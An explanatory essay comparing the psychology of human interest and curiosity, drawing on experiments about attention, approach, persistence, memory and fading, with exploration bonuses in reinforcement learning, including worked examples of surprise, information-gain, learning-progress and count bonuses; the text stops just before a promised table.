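# How much of the functional role of human interest do exploration bonuses fill?

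## Interest, exploration bonuses and what it means to fill a role

Interest is the state of being engaged by something new or complex that one feels able to understand. It keeps a child reading about volcanoes after the homework is done, and psychologists study it mostly because it helps people learn. In artificial intelligence, some learning programs receive an extra reward, called an exploration bonus, for meeting things they failed to predict or for getting better at predicting them. Engineers often call this bonus curiosity, and sometimes interest. Researchers can check how much of interest's role in people the bonus fills in a program. Whether the program would be interested if the bonus filled enough of that role is a philosophical question.

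### Interest and curiosity

Momentary interest, which psychologists call situational interest, is a passing response to a particular thing or situation, as when someone stops for two minutes to look at a clock with its works exposed in a shop window. Enduring interest, which they call individual or personal interest, is a lasting tendency to return to a subject, and it rests on what a person knows about the subject and how much they value it. A clock collector has this kind of interest even while asleep. *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) describes how situational interest can grow into individual interest. Something triggers an interest, the situation maintains it, and an individual interest begins to emerge, which may then become well developed.

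Enduring interest also leads back to momentary interest. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest* that enduring interest is only a readiness to re-engage. Even the collector therefore needs something to set it off on a given afternoon, such as a mechanism he has never seen, and he then feels momentary interest again.

Curiosity is the desire for a particular piece of missing information. Yan and colleagues distinguish it from momentary interest in several ways. A gap in knowledge triggers curiosity, while features of the thing itself, such as novelty or surprise, trigger interest. Curiosity ends when the person gets the answer, but interest tends to continue. Curiosity can also be unpleasant while it lasts.

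Some evidence supports the split. Noordewier and Gocłowska (2023), in *Shared and Unique Features of Epistemic Emotions*, asked people to recall episodes of six states, including curiosity and interest, and to rate what each was like. They expected both curiosity and interest to go with a lack of information. Curiosity did, but people remembered having enough information when they were interested. Both states went with a strong urge to explore. An obvious weakness of the method is that people looking back on an interesting episode may already have learned what there was to learn.

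Ordinary speakers also distinguish curiosity from interest, though slightly differently. Aslan, Fastrich and colleagues (2021), in *People's naïve belief about curiosity and interest*, had 126 American adults define both words at some length, and none treated them as the same. They described curiosity as a first, fleeting feeling linked to uncertainty, and interest as something stable, like a hobby. Their description of interest is closer to enduring interest than to the two minutes at the shop window.

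In *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) call the relation between curiosity and interest a matter of great debate. They reserve "interest" for the enjoyment and engagement a person feels after gaining the knowledge they sought, but many other authors use the two words interchangeably. A finding about curiosity is therefore some evidence about interest, but readers need to check what the experimenters measured.

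### What makes a thing interesting

The best-known account of momentary interest comes from the psychologist Paul Silvia. Like other appraisal theories, it holds that emotions arise from appraisals, which are quick and often unconscious judgements of what an event means for the person. Silvia's account needs only two appraisals for interest, that something is new, unexpected or complex, and that one is able to understand it. Psychologists class the second as a judgement of "coping potential".

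Noba's textbook module *Knowledge Emotions* uses this account to distinguish interest from surprise and confusion. Surprise requires only the judgement that something was unexpected. If the thing is also unfamiliar, people feel interested when they think they can understand it and confused when they think they can't. The same thing should therefore interest one person and confuse another. In line with this, film experts found clips from a local festival more interesting and less confusing than novices did.

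Silvia tested the idea in four experiments, published in 2005. People looked at random polygons and works of art, or read poetry, and gave their judgements on the spot rather than from memory. Silvia sometimes measured the two judgements and sometimes changed them. In one experiment, everyone read the same difficult poem, but only some readers got a clue to its meaning. Those readers felt more able to understand the poem and found it more interesting. Across the four experiments, the two judgements predicted interest, whether he measured it by ratings, choices or behaviour. They did not predict enjoyment, which suggests that they cause interest in particular rather than liking in general. When Dukes, Audrin and colleagues planned *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type* (2024), they took from his results a difference of 0.78 standard deviations, which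 is large by the standards of psychology.

Research on reading supports the same conclusion. The blog post *what makes something interesting* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Silvia names two groups of features that best predict how interesting a text is. The first group is novelty, complexity, vividness and surprise, and the second is coherence, concreteness and ease of reading.

Dukes and colleagues then tested whether two judgements are enough to account for interest outside the laboratory. Their four studies, with 993 people in all, covered passages from a popular self-help book, people leaving cinemas and ice-hockey matches, a week-long diary of interesting things, and an online survey about one recent interesting event. They compared Silvia's pair with a set of five that added pleasantness, relevance to one's goals and the breaking of norms. The set of five accounted for interest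 better in every study. In the online survey, the pair explained under 1% of the variation in the intensity of the episode, while the five explained 18%. Relevance to one's goals predicted interest in every sample.

That result weakens Silvia's account, but less than one might think from the numbers. The diary and the survey asked only about things people had already picked out as interesting, so neither could show what separates an interesting thing from a dull one. The survey's one question about coping asked whether human action could have avoided or changed the consequences of the event, which has little to do with understanding it. Dukes and colleagues conclude that the two-judgement account suits simple stimuli and that there may be more than one type of interest. It seems fair to keep Silvia's two judgements as the core, while recognising that they leave something out. In their review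 of the work on curiosity, Erdemli and colleagues also add that the thing has to matter to the person. They argue that noticing a gap in one's knowledge is not enough, since encyclopedias would then be addictive.

### What interest does

So much for what brings interest about. Its effects are the other half of the comparison, and psychologists credit it with five that matter here:

1. Interest directs attention to the thing that aroused it.
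2. It draws people towards new things that they might otherwise avoid, and gets them to explore.
3. It sustains persistence, so that people stay with something when it becomes hard or when nobody is paying them.
4. It strengthens memory for the material.
5. It fades as a person masters the thing, which frees the person for something else.

The last of these holds for momentary interest in a particular thing. Enduring interest often grows with knowledge, because someone who knows a subject well notices gaps that a beginner would miss.

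### Reinforcement learning and the bonus

Reinforcement learning is a way of getting a program to learn by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated maze or the real room around a robot. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its policy. The aim, in the standard statement that Murphy (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

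$$V_{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the situation the agent starts in, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $V_\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows policy $\pi$. The agent does not know this total, so it keeps a running guess, called the value estimate.

A small example shows how the guess improves. Imagine twenty rooms in a row, each with two doors. One door leads onward, the other back to the start, and the only reward is a 1 for leaving the last room by the right door. All value estimates begin at zero. A common learning rule corrects the estimate for a room after every move:

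new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + estimate for the next room − old estimate)

If the learning rate is one half, the agent's estimate for room 20 rises from 0 to 0.5 the first time it gets out. On the next successful run, it moves from room 19 to room 20, whose estimate is now 0.5, and raises its estimate for room 19 to 0.25. Over repeated runs, the estimates rise in rooms progressively closer to the start, and the agent adjusts its policy to favour the doors that lead to higher estimates.

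An agent that picks doors at random gets through twenty rooms about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576). Until its first success, every reward is zero, so every estimate stays at zero and the agent learns nothing.

An exploration bonus is one remedy. The agent's own learning algorithm computes an additional reward and adds it to the reward from the task:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \times \text{bonus}$$

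The weight $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. If it is zero, the agent learns only from the task reward. If it is too high, the agent may pursue the bonus and neglect the exit. Some experimenters drop the task reward and train the agent on the bonus alone.

Suppose the agent tries to predict what it will see behind each door, and the bonus is the size of its error, which is 1 on the first visit to a room and shrinks as the room becomes familiar. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching room 2 for the first time now gives a reward of 0.1, where the task gave none. The estimate for room 1 goes up, and the agent tends to take that door again. As room 2 becomes predictable, its bonus shrinks, but by then the agent is getting a bonus for reaching room 3. The agent moves down the row in this way without ever having seen the exit.

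That was a surprise bonus, which grows with how badly the agent predicted what it observed. An information-gain bonus grows with how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. A learning-progress bonus grows with how fast the agent's predictions or skills are improving. The three can differ sharply in practice, because something can remain hard to predict long after there is nothing left to learn from it.

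In Murphy's account, the agent computes even its ordinary reward internally, by comparing its state with its goal. This weakens the contrast people sometimes draw between the bonus as internal motivation and the task reward as external. A more telling difference is that the bonus depends on what the agent has already learned, so the same room can yield a large bonus on one visit and none on a later one. The bonus also enters learning as only one number per step. Unless someone builds in another connection, it can affect the agent only as any reward does, by changing the value estimates and the policy.

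Some psychologists think that human knowledge-seeking works in much the same way. Aslan and colleagues describe a framework, proposed by Kou Murayama and others in 2019, in which information is itself rewarding and people learn to seek it as they learn to seek any reward. Knowing more makes further information more valuable and easier to understand, so the process reinforces itself. The framework has no component called interest or curiosity, and treats these as names people give to the feelings the process produces. If that is right, an agent with a bonus has more in common with a curious person than the engineers' borrowed vocabulary would suggest. But Erdemli and colleagues object that the framework offers no explicit mechanism for how curiosity arises. Silvia's two judgements were meant to supply one for interest.

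### Functional roles and three verdicts

Comparing a person with a program requires a description that does not mention neurons or code. Philosophers use the idea of a functional role, which is what typically causes a state, what the state causes, and how it interacts with other states.

Thirst is an example of a state with a functional role. Salty food or a lack of water causes it, it makes people look for a drink, and it stops when they have had enough. Its effects also depend on what else they think, so a thirsty man who believes that a glass holds seawater won't drink from it. A phone alarm that gets an office worker to drink a glass of water every hour fills part of this role, but nobody would say that the phone is thirsty. Dehydration doesn't set the alarm off, and it still rings when the worker has just drunk three glasses.

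Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever state has the right functional role. (Psychologists also use "functionalist", as in Noba, for theories about what emotions are good for.) We can ask how much of a role something fills without first deciding whether functionalism is true. For the five effects of interest, there are three possible answers.

A bonus fills a role when it does the job through ordinary reward learning. For example, the agent in the row of rooms learns to head for rooms it cannot yet predict, as an interested person heads for something new, and it needs only the bonus and the usual correction of value estimates to do so.

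A bonus fills a role with an addition when the agent needs some further component to perform that role. Many agents keep a store of past experience and learn from it repeatedly. If the agent draws on the store at random, a surprising episode is no more likely to be replayed than a dull one, however large a bonus it earned. An engineer can add a rule that replays surprising episodes more often. The agent then does something like remembering better what interested it, but this is due to the rule as much as to the bonus.

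A role is unfilled when nothing in the agent performs it. For example, a simple agent might process all of every camera image at the same level of detail and be unable to turn the camera. A large exploration bonus may change where this agent goes next, but the agent cannot attend to one thing in an image more than another.

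## What experiments show interest does in people

The ideal test of whether interest causes any of its five supposed effects would randomly assign people to be interested or not, but nobody can do that directly. Some experimenters instead change what they show people, for instance by making it more predictable or by hiding how it will turn out. This can show what causes the behaviour, but it leaves some doubt about whether the change worked by affecting interest. Other experimenters ask people how interested or curious they are and check whether higher ratings go with different behaviour. Ratings measure the state more directly, but they may rise along with something else that causes the behaviour, such as how much the person already knew. Most of this research measured curiosity rather than interest.

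### Attention

Babies look away from a screen when they have had enough of it. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, used this to find out what holds their attention. Forty-two infants, seven or eight months old, sat on a parent's lap and watched an animated box. Every two seconds the box opened and showed either a toy or nothing. One box might hold its toy every time, another about half the time, and another hardly ever after the first look. Each sequence ran until the infant had looked away for one second. The parents wore headphones playing music and kept their eyes down so that they couldn't influence the child.

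The researchers needed to know how surprising each event would be to an infant who had seen everything up to that point. They compared the infants with an ideal learner, which starts with no expectation either way and simply counts. If the toy has appeared $a$ times in $n$ openings, the ideal learner's probability that it will appear next time is

$$p = \frac{a+1}{n+2}$$

and the surprise when it does appear is $-\log_2 p$, measured in bits. Suppose the toy has been there ten times out of ten. An eleventh appearance then has a probability of 11/12 and carries only 0.13 bits. An empty box has a probability of 1/12 and carries about 3.6 bits.

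The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits of surprise, when the ideal learner gave the event a 42% chance. With the single box, the effect was small and only just statistically significant. It was much larger when 30 other infants watched three boxes on one screen, with a different toy popping out of each. The chance of looking away rose by 31% for each unit of squared distance (in standard deviations) from the average surprise, compared with 5% for the single box.

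This is good evidence that how often a toy appeared affected where the infants looked. The researchers varied that frequency and shuffled toys, boxes and order between infants, so the appeal of a particular toy can't explain the result. That the infants were interested is an inference from where they looked, but a reasonable one, because the curve fits Silvia's two judgements. A toy that always appears offers nothing new, and Kidd and colleagues suggest that a very improbable event may signal that there is no pattern to learn.

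Altmann et al. (2024) cite work in which infants gave up on unlearnable sequences, and describe the possible explanation that infants explore where they are making progress in learning. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reviews research in which children were also least likely to turn away from material of medium complexity, and adults preferred images of medium complexity. A bonus that grows with surprise would match the rise in interest up to medium complexity but not the fall beyond it.

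Adults can say how curious they are. In *Eye movements reveal epistemic curiosity in human observers* (Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, 2015), twenty people read trivia questions, such as how many protons there are in uranium. After each question, they rated from 1 to 5 how curious they were about the answer and how confident they were that they knew it. An empty box then appeared at the top of the screen for a second and a half before the answer appeared inside it. A camera followed their eyes throughout.

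People looked sooner at the empty box where the answer was going to appear when they had rated their curiosity 5 than when they had rated it 1. They didn't move their eyes faster or more often. They looked earlier whether or not they felt confident about a question, so confidence does not explain the difference. Once the answer appeared, people also looked at it for longer if they had been curious, but they tended to be more surprised by those answers too, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of curiosity and surprise.

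These results rely on people's own ratings of their curiosity, since the experimenters did not assign how curious each person would be. But the ratings seem to track something that an outsider could detect. Baranes and colleagues trained a program on the eye movements of nineteen people, then used it to predict which questions a twentieth person had rated 5 for curiosity and which 1. They repeated this for each person in turn, and the program was right 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

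The ratings also produced a hump. People were most curious when they were moderately confident of the answer, and less so when they were sure of it or had no idea. Baranes and colleagues fitted this with a formula that Min Jeong Kang and colleagues had used in 2009:

$$\text{curiosity} = b_0 + b_1 p + b_2\, p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the $b$s are fitted to the data. The last term is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $p$ is one half, so a positive $b_2$ produces the hump. The infants' curve came from a different measure, but in both cases people seem to attend most to what they partly understand.

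*Overt Attention and Context Factors* is one of the few eye-movement studies of interest rather than curiosity. People who found a set of images interesting looked at each point for less time and moved their eyes more often than people who did not. So people seem to look around a picture that interests them, but look at one spot when they are curious about an answer. In both cases they select from what is already in view. This is a narrower task than deciding where to go next, and an agent could do either without the other.

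### Approach

In one experiment in *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left students in a room with ten electric-shock pens. The pens were supposedly left over from an earlier study, and the students could click them to pass the time. Half of the 54 students knew what each pen would do, because five had red stickers, which meant a shock, and five had green stickers, which meant no shock. The other half saw ten yellow stickers and knew only that some of the pens had batteries.

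According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students with yellow pens, who didn't know which ones would shock them, clicked about five, while the others clicked about one green pen and two red ones. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that the students who didn't know also got more shocks.

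Boredom may explain why people clicked the two red pens, which they knew would hurt. It doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because both had the same dull wait and differed in whether there was anything to find out. The result held when the experimenters gave each student ten pens of every colour, and again when they used sounds. In the sound version, people saw 48 buttons on a screen, each of which played either running water or nails on a chalkboard. Those whose buttons were mostly marked with a question mark clicked about 39 of them, compared with 28 for those whose buttons were mostly labelled with the sound they would play.

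Uncertainty therefore probably caused the clicking. Hsee and Ruan attribute the effect to curiosity, and it's hard to think of a better explanation, since people gained nothing else by clicking. People who clicked more of the sound buttons felt worse afterwards, as did people who had faced mostly uncertain buttons, so the unknown can evidently attract people without making them happier.

However, people may be less likely to act on their curiosity if they first think about how the result will make them feel. In an online version of the experiment, people could click on obscured pictures to reveal cockroaches, centipedes and similar creatures. They clicked on fewer pictures when the experimenters first asked them to predict how they would feel. A person may still be curious about a picture but choose not to uncover it.

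Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, measured curiosity differently, by the risk people would take to satisfy it. They showed 32 people films of magic tricks, each followed by a wheel of fortune showing the odds of winning a gamble, which ranged from about 17% to 83%. People who gambled might learn the trick's secret at the end if they won, but could expect an electric shock if they lost. They wore the electrodes throughout as a reminder. On other rounds the prize was food, and the experimenters had asked participants not to eat beforehand.

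People gambled less as the risk of a shock went up, so they did mind the shocks. At any given risk, they gambled more when they had rated themselves more curious about the trick. A one-unit increase in curiosity, on the scale used in the analysis, roughly tripled the odds of gambling. Wanting the food had almost the same effect. To test whether curious people simply misjudge the odds, as people in a good mood sometimes do, Lau and colleagues had 29 more people estimate their chances before each choice. For the magic tricks, the evidence favoured an explanation of these estimates that left out curiosity over one that included it, by a factor of about 175.

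The causal evidence is weaker here than with the pens. The experimenters set the risk, but people reported their own curiosity about each trick, and tricks differ in many ways. The choices were real behaviour, though, and the comparison with hunger is useful because the same people weighed both desires against the same threat.

Lau and colleagues also scanned the brains of 61 people, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of tricks. The ventral striatum, an area involved in wanting rewards, was more active when people went on to accept a gamble, whether for an answer or for food. In this group, wanting food influenced choices more than curiosity did. Although a shared brain area need not mean a shared calculation, the scans fit the idea that people approach an answer partly because they have come to expect it to be rewarding. A bonus gets an agent to approach something in the same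 way. Some researchers have also fitted the bonus formulas directly to people's choices.

### Persistence

People often say that they can keep going for hours at something that interests them, but this has been hard to test in experiments. One difficulty is that psychologists often measure interest by how long people stay with a task when they are free to stop. That measure is sensible for many purposes, but it can't also serve as evidence that interest makes people stay.

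Milyavskaya, Galla and colleagues (2021), in *More Effort, Less Fatigue*, avoided this problem by asking students how much they liked maths or school and measuring their choices separately. In two of their four studies, university students saw four digits, one after another, and had to add either one or three to each while holding them in memory. Someone who saw 3, 6, 2 and 9 had to type 4730 in the easy version and 6952 in the hard one. The students chose a version before every trial and got nothing extra for picking the hard one.

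The 63 students who did the task online mostly preferred the easy version, choosing the hard one 37% of the time. Those who liked maths chose the hard version more often, even after the researchers accounted for how good the students thought they were at maths. This confidence made no detectable difference once the analysis included liking.

This result did not hold up well. When about 150 students did the task in a laboratory, they chose the hard version only 17% of the time, and over a third picked it once or never. The researchers analysed these lopsided data in several ways, but only one analysis showed a significant link between liking maths and choosing the hard version, and it left out everyone who had hardly ever chosen it. Milyavskaya and colleagues call the evidence from this study mostly negative. The effect on tiredness did hold up. After each five-minute block, students who liked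 maths reported less mental exhaustion than those who didn't.

In the other two studies, American high school students could do simple subtractions, which they had been told would make them better problem solvers, or play Tetris and watch videos. Among 447 students, those who found school interesting spent more of their time on the subtractions (a correlation of 0.14) and felt less tempted by the alternatives (−0.18), but they did not solve more problems. Among 884 others, the correlation between liking maths and time spent on it was even weaker (0.07), though students who liked maths again found the work less tiring (−0.16).

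Milyavskaya and colleagues pooled the results and found correlations of 0.11 between interest and choosing the more effortful option, and −0.17 between interest and fatigue. Squaring these correlations shows that interest accounted for about 1% of the differences in effort and 3% of those in fatigue. Belief in one's own ability had a smaller pooled effect on effort, 0.06, but chance could easily have produced the difference between that and the effect of interest.

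None of this shows causation. In one study, the researchers tried to create interest by having students write about how they used their working memory in activities they enjoyed. Students wrote, for example, that working memory helps with phone numbers, and the exercise had no effect.

The effects may also be so small because the researchers tested liking for maths on dull tasks. Liking maths is closer to an enduring interest than to momentary interest, and someone who loves geometry may still see no reason to do simple subtraction for twenty minutes. The studies show that an enduring interest helps people a little with dull work in the same field. They provide less evidence about how long people stay with something that interests them at the time.

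In *The Resource Replenishment Function of Interest*, Thoman, Smith and Silvia (2011) hypothesized that interest restores mental resources used up by earlier effort. Milyavskaya and colleagues cite their work as showing that interest can make people try harder and persist longer on a later task than a good mood alone does, a useful comparison because it separates interest from pleasure. However, large replication projects led by Martin Hagger in 2016 and Kathleen Vohs in 2021 found almost no sign that effort on one task leaves people less able to exert effort on the next. Interest might still help with later work, but probably not by restoring depleted mental resources.

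Milyavskaya and colleagues note that interest might make effort less tiring or make the task more valuable, and that their studies don't show which. The difference matters for the comparison with agents. A bonus can make a task more valuable to an agent, but it can't relieve fatigue in the agent in the row of rooms, because that agent doesn't get tired.

### Memory

Most experiments on curiosity and memory use trivia questions. People read a question, rate how curious they are about the answer, and then see it. Later, usually without warning, the experimenter tests how many answers they remember. Kang and colleagues did this in 2009 and found that people remembered more of the answers they had been curious about. Other researchers have since replicated the finding, and the benefit has generally been at least as large in older adults as in young ones.

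In 2014 Matthias Gruber and colleagues showed people a photograph of an unrelated face while they waited for the answer to a question. People later remembered the faces better if they had badly wanted the answer. The benefit was larger in people who showed more activity in the midbrain and the hippocampus, which is involved in forming memories. These results suggested that curiosity briefly improves memory for whatever people encounter, even if it is unrelated to what they are curious about.

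If such a window existed for schoolwork, teachers could make good use of it. Keller, Salvi and colleagues (2024), in *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts*, replaced the faces with facts from science, history and English. Depending on their group, the 239 participants saw each fact either right after rating their curiosity, four seconds later, or just after seeing the answer. They then took a surprise multiple-choice test on the facts.

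People were worse at remembering facts that had appeared alongside the more intriguing questions, by around four or five percentage points in all three groups. Keller and colleagues had sorted the questions into intriguing and dull ones beforehand, using other people's ratings, so this result doesn't depend on what the participants said about their own curiosity. The participants' own curiosity ratings showed the same pattern. The odds of remembering the accompanying fact fell by about 7% with each extra point on a four-point scale.

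The explanation is probably competition for attention. A person who is very curious about a celebrity has little attention to spare for a fact about chemistry, whereas a face is easy to take in and unlike the question. Keller and colleagues tested memory immediately, so a benefit may still have appeared after a night's sleep. Curiosity appears to strengthen memory for what the person is curious about, and sometimes for a simple picture nearby, but to weaken memory somewhat for other material of the same kind. An agent that stored everything more firmly whenever its bonus was high would not reproduce this pattern.

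It is also unclear when the benefit arises. Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr (2026), in *Curiosity in younger and older adults*, gave 70 trivia questions to 80 younger adults (average age 20) and 80 older adults (average age 71). People rated their curiosity beforehand and then rated how satisfying they found each answer. A week later, they tried to recall the answers they had not already known.

Each extra point of satisfaction on a ten-point scale predicted about 19% higher odds of remembering the answer, so an answer rated 8 had more than twice the odds of being remembered as one rated 3. Curiosity did not predict recall. Age made no difference to either result.

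Hirsch and colleagues also calculated an "information prediction error" by subtracting curiosity from satisfaction. If someone rates their curiosity 4 and the answer 8, the error is +4, meaning the answer was better than expected. If the ratings are reversed, the error is −4, meaning the answer was disappointing. People remembered more of the answers with positive errors. But because satisfaction is part of the formula, the error would predict recall even if satisfaction alone affected it. The result by itself therefore doesn't show that people's memory depends on the same sort of error that drives learning in the agent's value estimates.

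This probably doesn't mean that earlier researchers were wrong about curiosity. Hirsch and colleagues put curiosity, satisfaction and confidence into one analysis, which estimates what each adds once the others are known. If wanting an answer makes people enjoy it more when it comes, and that enjoyment strengthens the memory, then curiosity would help people remember, but the analysis would attribute the whole effect to satisfaction. In this study, people who were more curious on average were also more satisfied on average, with a correlation of 0.60. Hirsch and colleagues also suggest that curiosity may have overlapped too much with confidence.

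They also describe an earlier study of 1,495 people that fits this explanation. Higher interest before the answer was associated with better recall, mostly because it was associated with higher interest after the answer, but in this much larger sample it also had a small separate association with recall. They cite another study, of younger and older adults, in which only the later rating predicted recall, as in their own study. People in that study had rated how interesting the answer was. So the memory benefit may come largely from the state that follows the answer, the only one Erdemli and colleagues call "interest".

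Apart from Keller and colleagues' sorted questions, this evidence rests on ratings. Some answers may be both more satisfying and easier to remember even when the person isn't interested, for example because they are funny or connect with something the person knows.

### Fading

Momentary interest often ends once a person learns the answer, whether to a trivia question about if camel's milk curdles or to a problem in the classroom. In 2014, Jerome Rotgans and Henk Schmidt compared this kind of interest to a thirst for knowledge. They had pupils rate their interest at several points while working on a problem. Interest rose when pupils realized there was something they couldn't explain, and fell as they learned the explanation. The ratings are self-reports, but because Rotgans and Schmidt followed the same pupils over time, they could at least see interest falling as knowledge grew.

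The behavioural counterpart is that the infants tended to look away once a toy had become predictable, as it had after appearing ten times in a row. In the experiment with three boxes, Kidd and colleagues checked whether the infants were just getting tired. The chance of looking away rose by about 3% with every sequence an infant had already seen, but predictability had a separate, additional effect.

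People may spend less time on a task because they are tired or because they have mastered it, and the two causes can be hard to tell apart. In a study by Milyavskaya and colleagues, high-school students worked over twenty minutes, spending 70% of their time on subtraction in the first four minutes and 44% in the last four. They had mastered subtraction years earlier, so a loss of interest in learning it is unlikely to explain the drop.

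According to *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, people turn their attention to more complicated patterns as they gain experience. One explanation the paper considers is that people prefer patterns slightly more complex than those they have already learned. If so, the level of difficulty they prefer rises as they learn, so simple patterns become dull and patterns that were once bewildering become interesting.

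This helps explain how interest in a subject can grow while interest in each part of it fades. Murayama (2022), in *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition*, describes the growth as a self-reinforcing loop. For example, the clock collector notices that he doesn't know how a certain clock keeps time when its case is tilted, and expects finding out to be worthwhile. He looks into it, and the discovery is rewarding.

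If the discovery was better than he expected, he then raises his estimate of how rewarding the next one will be, which is the same kind of correction that the agent makes to its value estimates. What he has learned also lets him ask a question he would not have thought of before, perhaps how clockmakers solved the same problem at sea. With a new question and a higher expectation of reward, he goes back to his books.

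An answer can satisfy one question and raise others, whereas a meal takes away hunger and does not normally create an appetite for another meal.

The loop can break at several points. The discovery may be disappointing, so the collector lowers his estimate for the next one. He may decide that the mathematics is beyond him, or that the books cost too much. He may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that he now understands clocks completely. The format of trivia questions tends to break the loop, because each question stands alone and its answer leads to no particular next question. Experiments that rely on them are therefore good for showing how interest fades but poor for showing how it grows.

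The evidence for growth is less direct than the evidence for fading. Students who know more about a subject tend to report more interest in it. The loop predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if interest led people to learn and knowledge did not increase interest. To show that each increases the other, researchers would have to follow people for months or years, and it's difficult to control what people learn over that long.

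Hidi and Renninger's four phases describe this longer course. For the child who reads about volcanoes, a film of an eruption triggers a momentary interest, which might fade within hours. A school project can then maintain it for several weeks, as long as the teacher keeps providing things to do. By the third phase, the child asks questions that nobody set and returns to the subject without being reminded. In the fourth, which may come only once the child has grown up and become a geologist, the interest can keep a person going through stretches of frustrating work.

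Hidi and Renninger hold that an interest at any phase can go dormant, slip back or disappear if nothing supports it. They based the model on many earlier studies, not on an experiment that took people through all four phases, so it is better read as a description of how interests commonly develop than as a demonstration of what causes each step.

People lose interest in a particular fact once they have learned it, but they often stay interested in the subject. A geologist who stopped wondering years ago why lava is hot may be more interested in volcanoes than ever. How long interest in a subject lasts depends partly on how much there is to learn about it. Most adults lose interest in noughts and crosses once they have worked out how to force a draw, because no further questions come up, while chess players can stay interested for a lifetime.

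## What the bonus formulas reward, and when they stop

The formula used for an exploration bonus largely determines whether an agent gives up what it has mastered, as adults give up noughts and crosses. The common formulas produce similar behaviour in an orderly world but very different behaviour in a random one.

### The formulas

A surprise bonus is the quantity that Kidd and colleagues calculated for the infants' boxes. If the agent's model gave an observation $o$ the probability $p(o)$, the agent earns

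$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p(o)$$

An observation the agent was sure of gets no bonus, one it gave a 50% chance gets a bonus of 1 bit, and one it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance gets about 10 bits.

Assigning a probability to something as large as a camera image is hard, so engineers often use prediction error instead. The agent predicts the next image, and its bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual image. If the agent treats its errors as following a bell curve of fixed width, the squared error and $-\log p$ rise and fall together. Murphy also describes Random Network Distillation, in which a neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers and a second network learns to predict them. The second network predicts well for observations like those it was trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar a new observation is.

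An information-gain bonus requires an agent with beliefs, in the form of a probability for each hypothesis $\theta$ about how its world works. The agent updates these probabilities after every observation, and the bonus measures how far they moved:

$$\text{information gain} = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid o)\, \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o)}{p(\theta)}$$

Mathematicians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi call it Bayesian surprise and, according to *Novelty or Surprise?*, named its unit the "wow". A hypothesis that doubles in probability contributes one wow, before weighting.

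A learning-progress bonus compares the agent's errors at two times:

$$\text{learning progress} = \text{average earlier error} - \text{average recent error}$$

Some bonuses reward the agent for reducing its prediction error. If its error in one room has fallen from 9 to 4, the bonus for that room is 5. If the error has stayed at 9, the bonus is zero. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes an early system built around this idea. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017) compares two versions of the agent's model and bases the bonus on how much more probable the same observation is under the newer version than under the older one.

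Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate how large the previous model's error would typically have been in the present situation. The bonus is this estimate minus the current error. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a constant multiple of it. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, which slightly overstates the result, because a lower limit on the bonus doesn't guarantee that a larger bonus means a larger gain.

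The count bonus needs no model. An agent that has visited a situation $N$ times receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the hundredth visit brings a tenth of the bonus that the first did.

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared fourteen bonus formulas, including several that reward any change in the agent's estimates, whether or not its predictions improve.

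### Two coins

Suppose an agent can look at either of two coins. One always lands heads and the other is fair, but the agent doesn't know this. It makes predictions using Laplace's rule, the counting formula from the infant study.

The agent starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2, so the first head carries 1 bit of surprise. On the coin that always lands heads, the probability rises to 2/3 after one look, and the next head carries 0.585 bits. After eight looks, the probability is 9/10 and the surprise is 0.152 bits. Learning progress, defined here as the drop in surprise after each look, is 0.415 bits for the first look and 0.018 bits for the eighth.

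The fair coin gives the agent nothing similar to learn. When the agent has seen as many heads as tails, either result carries exactly 1 bit of surprise. Otherwise, the average surprise is slightly more than 1 bit, because the agent expects one side more than it should.

The agent can still learn something from the fair coin, namely that it is fair. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for how much an agent should expect to learn before it looks:

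$$\text{expected information gain} = H[\text{next observation}] - \text{average of } H[\text{next observation, if } \theta \text{ were known}]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average surprise of a random event. Before the first toss, the agent's uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. The agent considers every bias equally likely, and most biases leave the result in doubt, so learning the coin's exact bias would still leave an average of 0.72 bits. The expected gain is therefore 0.28 bits.

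The table shows both coins and assumes that the fair coin has come up heads and tails equally often at each point. The count used in the count bonus includes the look the agent is about to take.

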